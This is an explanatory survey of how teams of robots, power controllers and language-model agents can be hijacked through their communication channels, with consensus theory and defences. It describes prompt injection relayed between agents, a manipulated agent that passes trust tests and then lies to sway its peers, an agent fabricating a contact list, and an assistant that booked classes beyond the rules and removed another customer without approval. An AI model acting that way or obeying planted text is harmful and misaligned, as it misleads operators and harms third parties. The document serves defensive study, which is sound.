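# Hijacking teams of software agents through their communication channels

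## Collaborating agents, their channels and what hijacking means

An agent here is a program that takes in information, decides what to do and acts for a person or organisation, called its operator, either in software or by controlling a machine. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose behaviour depends on one another's output. A channel is any path by which one agent's output reaches another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts structured network requests, messages in ordinary language, and shared files that agents read and write as channels. Hijacking through a channel means making agents serve an attacker by controlling what they receive from one another. The attacker may do this without breaking into any of the agents.

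### Three teams

Suppose three robots track a target along a corridor. Their cameras are imprecise, so they radio their estimates to each other, and each robot repeatedly replaces its own estimate with the average until they all agree. Engineers call this kind of procedure consensus. If the robots first estimate that the target is at 10, 11 and 12 metres, the average is 11. If all the cameras still work but an attacker changes the 12 to 42 on its way to the other two robots, those two compute an average of 21 and drive to an empty stretch of corridor.

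For example, three battery units might feed a small power network. Each controller reports its unit's output as a fraction of capacity and adjusts that output until the fractions match. If each unit has a capacity of 100 kilowatts and demand is 150 kilowatts, all three settle at 50 per cent. A false report that one unit is running at 90 per cent makes the other two raise their output to reduce its load, although it is actually running at 50 per cent.

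The remaining kind of team runs on large language models. An orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and collects the results, might have one worker read the invoices in a mailbox and another update the accounts. These agents mostly exchange prose. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats these free-form messages as a main difference from older distributed software, which used rigid formats. This matters for security because nobody can write a check for a paragraph that is as simple as a robot's rule for rejecting positions outside the building.

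The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent connects to tools, data and applications. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how agents from different makers find one another, delegate tasks and return results.

It is hard to say how many such teams exist. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists production uses in supply chains, finance and phones, including a Huawei assistant that hands long tasks to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, found that deliberately connected teams were rare outside coding tools, though separate agents came into contact by accident through shared documents, calendars and code. Neither source gives a reliable count, because the foundation has a protocol to promote and the consultation was small.

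### What an attacker can do to a channel

Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, told designers of Internet protocols to assume an attacker with nearly complete control of the wire. Many attackers have less than that, and it helps to separate the things they might do:

- Listen. This disturbs nothing by itself, but it yields secrets and raw material for other attacks.
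- Block messages, so that an agent acts on old information or stops.
- Delay or reorder them. The specification of the network-management protocol SNMPv2, which Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia reproduces, lists this as a threat and notes that networks do it naturally. A modest malicious delay can therefore pass for ordinary congestion.
- Replay a genuine message. The attacker need not understand it: a recorded order to buy shares, sent again, may buy them twice.
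- Alter a message in transit, for example by changing the delivery address on an order and leaving the card number alone.
- Forge a message from scratch.
- Impersonate a member of the team, perhaps in both directions at once, so that two agents each exchange messages with the attacker in place of the other.

These attacks differ in what they require. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) studies a controller that exchanges measurements and commands with a physical plant over a network. It classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, how much of the traffic they can read, and how much of it they can disrupt. Replay requires no knowledge of the plant, while a fully covert attack requires an accurate model of the plant, the controller and the alarm.

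Many defences resemble this alarm. A detector predicts each measurement and computes a residue $r_k$, a weighted gap between the reading and the estimate. It raises an alarm when $\|r_k\| \ge \delta_r + \delta_\alpha$, where $\delta_r$ allows for ordinary noise and $\delta_\alpha$ keeps false alarms acceptably rare. An attacker can exploit that margin with what Teixeira and colleagues call a bias injection attack, in which a steady false signal keeps the residue below the threshold while the plant drifts into an unsafe state. The attacker needs only limited knowledge of the system and does not need to observe its current state. Teixeira and colleagues staged four of their five attack scenarios on four connected water tanks under wireless control.

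### Where the attacker stands

An outsider on the link sits between the agents, within radio range of the robots or in control of a router. Rescorla and Korver had this attacker in mind. They assume that the machines at both ends are not compromised, and call protection against a compromised machine "extraordinarily difficult". In the agent-in-the-middle experiments on language-model teams, the attacker also sits between the agents.

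A compromised agent is a team member that an attacker controls or has fooled. Its peers still act on what it sends, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. In the mathematical literature, a Byzantine agent is a member that may behave in any way, including telling different neighbours different things. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, a draft that has since expired, argued that the Internet's threat model should also cover compromised and malicious endpoints. The case looks stronger still for agent teams. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, warns that one compromised agent can set off cascading failures by spreading false information and by exploiting the mechanisms a team uses to reach agreement.

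An attacker in the last position needs no access to a link or an agent. The attacker writes an email, a web page or a code comment and waits for an agent to read it. With language models this works through prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is meant to process in one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) separates direct injection, through input such as a user's own message, from indirect injection, through a document, a search result or a tool's response.

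If the agent that read the planted text passes the demand to a peer, the peer receives an inter-agent injection. The wording may be the same, but it now comes from a member of the team. At that point the first agent is a compromised agent, even though its software and keys are unchanged.

### What collaboration adds

A lone agent can also follow a planted instruction. One risk that teams add is that agents readily accept instructions from each other. Reid and colleagues observe that agents tend to assume someone has approved a request from upstream, and that developers generally do not train language models to question the authority behind an instruction.

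Errors also pass from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues cite work by Barrak on a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step predicted failure better than anything else. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the mistakes that reached them. Adding more agents to vote on the answer helps less than one would hope, because models often make the same mistakes. In an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited in the same report, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. These errors occurred without an attacker, but an attacker who can choose the error and where it enters benefits from the same weak correction. Schroeder de Witt concludes that securing agents one by one cannot secure the system they form. This is an argument for a research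 programme, not a measured result, though the pipeline findings are consistent with it.

A program can also be led to use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. This is called the confused deputy problem, after an episode at the timesharing company Tymshare that Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it destroy the billing records.

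The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose, and it had no way to specify which of its two sources of authority it was using for a given request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wants output in a file must give the compiler a capability for that file, and so cannot direct the compiler to a file the user could not already write to.

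*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an equivalent case for language-model agents. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent but omits that its own mandate was only to read. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential, and the service at the end of the chain authenticates the caller and executes the payment. The service cannot distinguish this payment from one the user wanted.

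The compiler followed a fixed rule, which someone could find and change, whereas a language model's decision to comply is probabilistic and depends on the surrounding text. The authority behind that decision also passes through several people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives as document content, where no one expects a command.

The natural fix is to limit the authority passed on at each delegation, so that an orchestrator with only read permission can pass on only read permission. That would have stopped the invoice payment. However, *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which checks permissions but ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe. For example, such a monitor would not stop an agent that is allowed to post public comments from including a password in one.

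### Encryption, signatures and their limit

Encryption scrambles a message with a key so that people without the right key cannot read it. Message authentication lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver, who holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. If even one character of the message has changed, the tags no longer match. A digital signature also detects tampering, but it uses a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the public key.

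Encryption keeps an outsider on the link from reading messages. Authentication lets the receiver detect alteration, forgery and impersonation, provided that the keys stay secret and the receiver knows whose key is whose. A replayed message still carries its valid tag, so designers add a counter or a timestamp and have the receiver reject anything stale. None of these measures prevents blocking, because cryptography cannot get a message through a jammed radio band. They don't prevent delay either, though a timestamp exposes it.

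A valid signature shows whose key signed a message, but not whether the key was stolen or the sender was fooled. If every agent in the invoice case had signed every message, every signature would have been valid. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy and the stolen credential as separate threats. The distinction is useful because a system can try to detect a credential in the wrong hands, but in the confused-deputy case the credential never leaves its rightful holder.

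In A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card", which describes what it can do and where to send it work. The current version of the standard lets the publisher sign the card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises developers to verify that signature and then decide separately whether to delegate anything to the organisation that holds the key. The card's text also goes into the reading agent's prompt, so a correctly signed card can still contain an injection.

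Long before language models, Rescorla and Korver distinguished authentication, which identifies a party, from authorisation, which determines what that party may do. Agent teams also need provenance, a record of where a request originated and which agents handled it. The finance agent was authentic and authorised to make payments, but the service had no such record for the request.

### Trouble without a hijacker

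A team of agents can go wrong without an attacker, through an honest fault, meaning one that nobody intended. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. As Reid and colleagues retell it, another agent went to look for the list and created an empty file with a plausible name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

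An agent can also do harm while doing its job. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to a news report from August about an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step, and no third party had steered the assistant.

Neither case counts as hijacking, but both are informative about channels. An attacker with access to the Village's shared files could have planted that empty file on purpose, and the agents that found it would have seen the same evidence. An attacker can also choose the most damaging falsehood and the worst moment to plant it, and revise it whenever a defence catches it. A team's record against accidental errors therefore probably overstates its resistance to deliberate ones.

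### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of, but no others. Those assumptions can be substantial. Teixeira and colleagues, for instance, model a network that never loses or delays data on its own, though real wireless links constantly do. Simulations can follow a disturbance through hundreds of machines that no laboratory could afford to damage, but they often assume the attacker already has access, and the size of the damage depends on the simulated physics. Experiments with real robots include real noise and delays, but usually involve only a handful of machines in one room.

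Researchers usually measure attacks on language-model agents by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached a stated goal. The rate is specific to the models, prompts and permissions tested, and it goes out of date quickly as developers replace the models. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 on attacks for every one on defence. The reviewers also scored the papers' quality out of five. Clarity about the assumed attacker averaged 4.1, while real-world applicability averaged 2.9, the lowest of the four measures. These scores are the reviewers' own judgement, but they are consistent with a literature that specifies attackers better than it establishes whether they could operate outside the laboratory.

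When researchers find a weakness in a shipped product, they show that an attack path existed in software people had installed, but not that anyone used it. An attack on a system in use shows that someone did use such a path, but only in that system on that occasion. Incidents cannot establish how often hijackings happen, because victims do not report every attack and nobody can count the ones that go unnoticed.

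## What mathematics proves about a lying member of a group

### Plain averaging

Three honest robots estimate the distance to a target as 10, 12 and 14 metres. A fourth robot, hijacked by an attacker, broadcasts 100 in every round. If each honest robot replaces its estimate with the mean of all four values, all three estimates become (10 + 12 + 14 + 100)/4 = 34 after the first round, 50.5 after the second and 62.9 after the third. Each further round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 100, so the estimates reach 95 after ten rounds and tend to 100.

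The honest robots' starting readings have no effect on the final value. If those robots start at 0, they still finish at 100, and if the hijacked robot broadcasts 13 instead, they finish at 13. The attacker gains control by repeating the same value. If the hijacked robot sent 100 once and then joined in the averaging, the team would settle at 34, which is wrong but still depends on all four starting values.

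The robots are following a rule called linear consensus. In each round, agent $i$ computes

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j[t],$$

where the sum covers the agent itself and its neighbours, meaning the agents whose messages it receives. The weights add up to 1, and none of them falls below some fixed positive minimum. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study what compromised members can do to agents that use only this kind of local information. In a fixed network without attackers, linear consensus succeeds if and only if at least one agent can get its information to all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

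That condition also explains the hijacking. If an agent ignores its neighbours, no other agent can influence it, so it is the only one that can still reach everyone. If it does reach everyone, the team agrees on its value. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that a single agent can bring the team to any value by holding that value constant.

### How many liars a group can survive

The older theory starts from a harsher case, the Byzantine agent, which can send different values to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Some of them, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. The paper assumes that every message arrives and that each receiver knows who sent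 it.

With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before and cannot tell the two situations apart, so it must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

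Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning like this, and refer them to the rigorous proof in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an earlier paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport. Until that paper appeared, engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

The argument extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose a procedure let $3m$ generals withstand $m$ traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating $m$ of the $3m$. A single traitor among the three would control at most $m$ simulated generals, so the three would withstand one traitor. Since that is impossible, a group needs at least $3m + 1$ members to withstand $m$ traitors.

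Four generals are enough to reach agreement despite one traitor. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander sent, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and only one false copy. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice.

Lamport and colleagues show that the limit in their problem still holds if the generals only need to agree approximately, as robots do. In this version, the commander names a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could do that despite a traitor, they could also solve the original problem by having the commander use one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat".

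A second limit is set by the network's connectivity, roughly the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network into separate pieces. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) gives the two classical conditions together: $n$ agents, $f$ of them Byzantine, can reach exact agreement if and only if $n \ge 3f+1$ and the connectivity is at least $2f+1$. This means the liars must number fewer than a third of the agents and fewer than half the connectivity.

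The case of one liar explains the second condition. If a value travels to a distant agent by two separate routes and a relay on one of them changes it, the receiver gets two conflicting reports and cannot tell which is true. A third separate route lets the receiver go with the majority, as *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) illustrates. With $f$ liars, $2f+1$ routes that share no relay always deliver at least $f+1$ true copies.

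Digital signatures weaken these limits. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, two lieutenants who compare contradictory signed orders know that the commander is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure with signatures that works for any number of traitors, but it only makes the loyal members agree on what the commander sent. They note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution can at most ensure that every processor uses the same ones. The hijacked robot could sign its 100 in every round, send it to everybody, and still meet every requirement of the generals' problem.

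### Dropping the extremes

The robots need some protection against the value itself. Classical procedures also ask a lot of each agent, which must typically relay messages across the network or know about separate routes through it. LeBlanc and colleagues analyse a much lighter rule, the weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm (W-MSR), which roboticists have since tried on real teams. Its one setting is a number $F$, the most liars that the operator expects. In each round an honest agent does the following:

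1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It looks at the values strictly larger than its own. If there are at least $F$ of them, it drops the $F$ largest, and if there are fewer, it drops them all. It then treats the values strictly smaller than its own in the same way, starting from the smallest.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

With $F = 1$ and equal weights, the first round of the four-robot example now goes like this:

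| Robot holds | Receives | Drops | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12, 14, 100 | 100 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 |
| 12 | 10, 14, 100 | 10, 100 | 12, 14 | 13 |
| 14 | 10, 12, 100 | 10, 100 | 12, 14 | 13 |

In later rounds the first robot climbs towards the other two, and all three settle at 13.

Liars cannot push the honest agents outside the range they started in. Any value above the highest honest value must come from a liar. An honest agent has at most $F$ lying neighbours, so all such values are among the $F$ largest it receives, and it drops them. It likewise drops any value below the lowest honest value. The values it keeps therefore lie in the honest range, and so does any average of them. LeBlanc and colleagues prove this for every network, however sparse, including when the liars are Byzantine.

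The liar can still influence the result within the range of honest readings. The honest average was 12, but the team settled at 13 because the robots kept dropping low honest values while dropping the false 100 instead of a high honest one. If the hijacked robot broadcasts 0 instead, they settle at 11. A plausible lie can shift the result slightly more than an outrageous one. A constant broadcast of 14 brings the team to about 13.2, because the robot that already holds 14 does not drop it. An error of a metre may be harmless when the honest readings span four metres. The liar's influence matters more if the readings are spread widely, or if the team needs the exact average, as it would when sharing out a load. False data in a power network can likewise go undetected if every number looks reasonable.

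*Resilient Average Consensus* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme meant to recover the exact average. Each agent sends its own value along with the neighbours' values it used to compute it. The neighbours then check that the agent copied their values and did the arithmetic correctly. If either check fails, they estimate the error and compensate for it. The scheme assumes that no two misbehaving agents are neighbours. Neither check applies to an agent's first reading, a weakness that W-MSR lacks. If a robot claims to have measured 100 and then averages faithfully, it passes both checks and the team ends at 34. W-MSR keeps the other robots between 10 and 14 in that case, so an operator has to decide which kind of error is worse.

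### Why a well-connected network can still fail

The robots must agree as well as stay in range, and whether they can agree depends on who can hear whom. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent hears everyone in its own group and exactly two members of the other. If one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20 and $F = 2$, each agent sees two values that differ from its own, drops both and stays where it is. The team therefore never agrees, even though none of its members is lying.

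This network has connectivity 5, which is just enough to satisfy the classical condition for two Byzantine agents. Pirani and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two fully connected groups of equal size are joined by one link per member. With 100 agents the connectivity is 50, and the classical limits would permit up to 24 Byzantine members. Yet W-MSR can deadlock here with $F = 1$ and no agent lying, because each agent receives only one value from the other group and discards it. Connectivity counts routes through the whole network, but W-MSR agents use only the values their direct neighbours send.

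LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a different property. A set of agents is *r-reachable* if at least one member has at least $r$ neighbours outside the set. A network is *r-robust* if, for every two non-empty sets that share no agents, at least one is r-reachable. In the two-group example neither group is 3-reachable, so the network is not 3-robust. If one agent had three neighbours in the other group, it could discard only two of them, and the third would start to pull it towards that group.

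When some agents lie, this isn't enough. There may be only a few members with enough outside neighbours, and an attacker may hijack precisely those. LeBlanc and colleagues show a 3-robust network in which two malicious agents are the only such members of their respective groups, and by holding their values constant they keep the groups apart for good. The stronger property counts how many of these gateways there are. A network is *(r, s)-robust* if, for every two non-empty sets with no agent in common, at least one of these statements is true:

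- every member of the first set has at least $r$ neighbours outside that set;
- every member of the second set has at least $r$ neighbours outside that set;
- the two sets together contain at least $s$ agents that each have at least $r$ neighbours outside their own set.

The main theorem concerns malicious agents, which may send any value but must send the same one to all their neighbours. If the whole network contains at most $F$ of them, W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement if and only if the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust.

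To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails. Then there are two sets of agents that contain at most $F$ gateways in total, where a gateway is an agent with at least $F+1$ neighbours outside its own set. The attacker hijacks all the gateways and holds their values constant. One set starts at a low value, the other at a high value, and all other agents start in between. At least one honest agent remains in each set. It has at most $F$ neighbours outside its set, so it discards every value they send and never changes its own.

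To prove the converse, suppose the condition holds but a gap remains between the highest and lowest honest values. Let the two sets be the agents near the top and those near the bottom. At least one gateway must be honest. It has $F+1$ neighbours outside its set and can discard only $F$ of their values on that side, so at least one outside value pulls it inwards by a minimum amount. The other honest agents near the extremes move inwards in the same way, one after another, which eventually contradicts the assumption that a gap remains.

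The four-robot team passes the test for $F = 1$. For any two sets, one has at most two robots, and each robot in that set can hear at least two outside it.

A different condition covers larger attacks that are spread out, so that each honest agent has at most $F$ malicious neighbours even if the team has many more malicious agents in total. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, summarise the result that $(2F+1)$-robustness is sufficient for agreement in this case, and also against $F$ Byzantine agents in the whole network. This condition isn't strictly necessary, but LeBlanc and colleagues found networks in which agreement failed when they relaxed it for malicious neighbours.

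### What the operator has to get right

These theorems hold even against a powerful attacker, including one who knows the whole network and what every honest agent intends to do. But they require the operator to know or arrange several things, and the guarantee can fail if one of them is wrong.

Yuan and Ishii describe $F$ as a "level of caution" that the operator sets from past experience, perhaps with a safety margin. Setting $F$ too low can let liars control the result, rather than just cause a small error. If a fifth robot joins the example and also broadcasts 100 while $F$ stays at 1, each honest robot drops one 100 and keeps the other. The honest robots move to 34, 42 and 42 in the first round, and eventually to 100. Setting $F$ too high can prevent honest robots from agreeing. With $F = 2$, four honest robots at 10, 12, 14 and 16 split into one pair that settles at 12 and another at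 14.

A bound $F$ on the number of liars is also useful only if the agents can count the group's members. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many members and can exceed any $F$ with a single radio. The generals' problem likewise assumes that agents can tell members apart, since each receiver must know who sent a message.

Robustness requires many links. A network in which each of $n$ agents hears all the others has the most links possible and is $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust (half of $n$, rounded up). A team therefore needs at least five agents to be 3-robust, which is the sufficient condition against one Byzantine member. Larger teams don't need every agent to hear all the others. Usevitch and Panagou arrange the agents in a ring, let each one hear the $k$ agents before it, and prove that the network is at least $\lceil k/2 \rceil$-robust however many agents there are. To protect against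 three malicious neighbours around each agent, an operator would need $k = 13$, whether the team has 50 agents or 5,000. That is feasible for computers on a wired network, but harder for robots whose radio signals weaken behind walls. Zheng and colleagues say that such requirements may be hard to satisfy in practice.

Measuring an existing network's robustness is also hard. Usevitch and Panagou cite proofs that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary networks, which means no known method is fast on all large cases. An operator is usually better off building a network from a pattern with known robustness.

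Yuan and Ishii show that a sparser network can be enough if agents relay messages over several hops. However, a liar can then falsify the messages it relays as well as its own, so $f$ liars can produce more than $f$ false values. Their filter therefore uses the routes the messages took to identify and drop the extreme values that some group of $f$ agents could have produced. To do this, each agent has to know the surrounding network and be able to tell which neighbour handed it each message.

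In its basic form, W-MSR works in rounds, with every agent updating at once. Yuan and Ishii extend their version to delayed messages and agents that update at different times. But they also note an old result that even one misbehaving agent can make exact agreement impossible when the procedure is deterministic and there are no common rounds.

Finally, an agent can drop the largest value only if the values have an order. Positions in a plane have no natural order. If three robots at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) filter each coordinate separately, they are guaranteed only to stay inside a square that includes (10, 10), a point well outside the triangle they form. Written answers have no natural order either, and a lie in prose may look no more extreme than the truth. The generals' majority vote doesn't need an order, but it needs honest members to send identical answers. Two honest language-model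 agents that agree about a piece of code will rarely describe it in the same words.

### A forged link in place of a lying sender

All of these results describe lying members, but the proof about the honest range also applies when an attacker alters messages on a radio link without hijacking a robot. The receiver gets the same number that a hijacked robot would have sent, so its calculation is the same. The proof holds as long as no robot receives more than $F$ false values per round. Lamport and colleagues similarly treat a broken line between two processors as indistinguishable from a broken processor when messages are unsigned.

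The equivalence has limits. A robot on a shared radio channel normally sends everyone the same thing, so researchers often use the milder malicious model for wireless teams. An attacker on the links can change one copy and leave another alone, which makes an honest broadcaster look Byzantine. Suppose three honest robots hold 10, 12 and 14, with $F = 1$, and the attacker changes the middle robot's message to 0 for the first robot and to 100 for the third. The first robot receives 0 and 14, the middle receives 10 and 14, and the third receives 10 and 100. Each drops both values it receives, so nobody ever moves. If the attacker had to send the first and third robots the same false number, the gap between them would halve every round, whatever the number was. An operator defending against forged links should therefore use the conditions for Byzantine agents.

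Liars are also harder to count when an attacker tampers with messages in transit. An attacker who controls a router that carries all the traffic counts as a whole team of liars, and none of the theorems here hold in that case. If the attacker instead forges every message to a single robot, the analysis can treat that robot as the faulty member rather than count all its peers as liars. The guarantee then still protects the rest of the team but no longer covers the isolated robot, even though it is honest and its software is untouched.

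In practice, the difference between a hijacked robot and a forged link matters most when assigning blame. A defence that identifies a liar and cuts it off, as the scheme of Zheng and colleagues may do, would expel an honest robot whose messages someone else had altered. Message authentication lets robots reject the altered messages, but they would still accept the 100 sent by a hijacked robot.

### Stubborn language-model agents

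A September 2026 press notice, idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), describes how one manipulated AI agent can sway a network by insisting on its position. The work behind it had appeared in March, when Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied a model of human opinion to teams of language-model agents. They get round the problem of ranking prose by having each agent report a probability for every possible answer to a multiple-choice question. The model, which Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990, then describes how these opinions change:

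$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $s_i$ is its starting opinion. $\gamma_i$ is how strongly the agent is pulled back toward its starting opinion, $\alpha_i$ is how much it sticks to its current opinion, and $w_{ij}$ is how much of its attention it gives to peer $j$.

If $\gamma_i$ is zero for every agent, the model reduces to linear consensus. The four robots are a special case in which each honest robot has $\alpha = 1/4$ and gives each peer a third of its attention, while the hijacked one has $\alpha = 1$. As in that case, one completely stubborn agent takes over all the agreeable agents connected to it. Abedini and colleagues credit this result to Friedkin and Johnsen, and themselves work out what happens when the honest agents also hold on to their starting opinions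 to some degree.

In that case the attacker no longer wins outright. The team's final average is a weighted mixture of everyone's starting opinions, and the question is how large a share the attacker gets. It depends on the attacker's position, on the attention $w_a$ that its peers give it, and on their susceptibility

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha+\gamma\alpha},$$

which is the share of an honest agent's settled opinion that comes from its peers. For six agents with $\psi = 0.5$ who divide their attention equally, the formulas give these results:

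| Attacker's position | Share of the final average | What the attacker needs for more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | $\psi$ above 0.4 |
| Member of a fully connected team | 31% | more than 67% of each peer's attention |
| Outer member of a star | 23% | impossible at this $\psi$ |

About 17 percentage points of each share are the attacker's own opinion, which counts as one of the six. The order of the three positions is a theorem for all teams of three or more under the model's assumptions. As an equally attentive team grows, an attacker's share falls to zero in a fully connected network or on the outside of a star, but only to $\psi$ at the hub. This is a concern for teams built around an orchestrator, because the orchestrator is the hub.

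The proofs assume that influence is linear, that the influence weights stay fixed and that all honest agents are equally susceptible. They also assume that the attacker can only use persuasion. The attacker can prompt the agent it controls to argue for a false answer, but it cannot rewrite another agent's instructions, change the network or speak out of turn. The proofs don't cover an inter-agent injection that makes a peer change sides at once.

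Abedini and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way, using teams of four, six and eight agents on six models, with 200 questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. They gave the attacker a wrong answer and instructed it to defend that answer for ten rounds. The agents never saw the equation. The researchers fitted it afterwards to the probabilities the agents had reported, and it accounted for between 85 and 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the model and task. When they fitted it only to the first seven rounds, it still accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in the last three.

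This is a good fit for such a simple formula, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompts told agents how agreeable and persuasive to be, so the experimenters had built some of the model's variables into the experiment. Opinions also usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also have been accurate.

Experiments with teams of six matched the predicted order of positions. Honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one 65 per cent of the time when the attacker was at the hub of a star, 33 per cent in a fully connected team and 24 per cent when the attacker was on the outside of a star. These rates are averaged over models and settings, and include only questions that the team got right without an attacker. They differ from the shares in the table above, which measure average opinion rather than changed answers.

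Based on the model, one defence is to make honest agents more stubborn. This generally reduced the attacks' success but had little effect on the smallest language model, Ministral-3-14B. It has the same drawback as a large $F$ in W-MSR, because agents that resist a liar also resist an honest agent that is right. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the attacker's weight instead. The system's owner first asked every agent ten questions with known answers, squared each agent's accuracy to get a trust score, and showed that score next to the agent's messages. An agent that got 80 per cent right scored 0.64. Against an attacker that lied from the start, this cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-235B from 22 to 3 per cent.

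An attacker that answered the ten questions honestly and lied afterwards did better than it would have with no defence. Its success rate was 61 per cent on Qwen3-235B, and on GPT-OSS-120B it rose from 9 to 95 per cent, because the agents were now instructed to follow the attacker, which had an excellent score. When the owner kept testing the agents on a random fifth of the later questions, which requires knowing the answers to those questions in advance, the rates fell to 8 and 15 per cent. Abedini and colleagues leave open the case of an attacker that is truthful on everything the tests cover and lies only about the few decisions it wants to change.

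## Simulated attacks on power networks and vehicle platoons

The proofs about averaging assume that values change only when an agent updates them. In a power network or a line of cars, each value also controls a machine, whose response affects the next round of messages. A false value can therefore cause an oscillation or a crash that an analysis of the averaging rule alone would miss. Researchers study these attacks mostly in simulation because testing them on a real power network could cause a blackout.

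### A microgrid that corrects its own frequency

A microgrid is a small power network that can run while cut off from the main grid. Its batteries and solar panels feed it through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Each inverter typically follows a local rule called droop control, which lowers its frequency as it supplies more power. Because all the inverters settle at one common frequency, this rule makes them share the load without exchanging messages, but the common frequency ends up below the intended one.

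Take the three battery units described earlier, sharing a demand of 150 kilowatts. Suppose the intended frequency is 50 hertz and each inverter lowers its frequency by 0.01 hertz per kilowatt. Each unit then supplies 50 kilowatts, and the network runs at 49.5 hertz. A second layer, called secondary control, brings it back to 50. Controller $i$ adds a correction $\Omega_i$ to its frequency and keeps adjusting it by a rule such as

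$$k\,\dot\Omega_i = (50 - f) + \sum_j (\Omega_j - \Omega_i),$$

where $f$ is the frequency the controller measures, the sum covers its neighbours, and $k$ sets how slowly it reacts. The first term pushes the frequency towards 50. The second is consensus, which keeps the corrections equal so that the units go on sharing the load equally. Without an attack, all three corrections settle at 0.5 hertz.

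Now an attacker adds 0.3 hertz to the correction that the second unit reports to the first. Once the network settles, the left-hand sides are zero. Adding the three equations cancels the true differences and leaves $3(f - 50) = 0.3$, so the network runs at 50.1 hertz. The first unit supplies 56.7 kilowatts and the others 46.7 each. All three controllers measure the frequency accurately but don't bring it back to 50 hertz. The false message keeps the first unit's correction too high, and that unit's accurate reports then keep the other two corrections too high.

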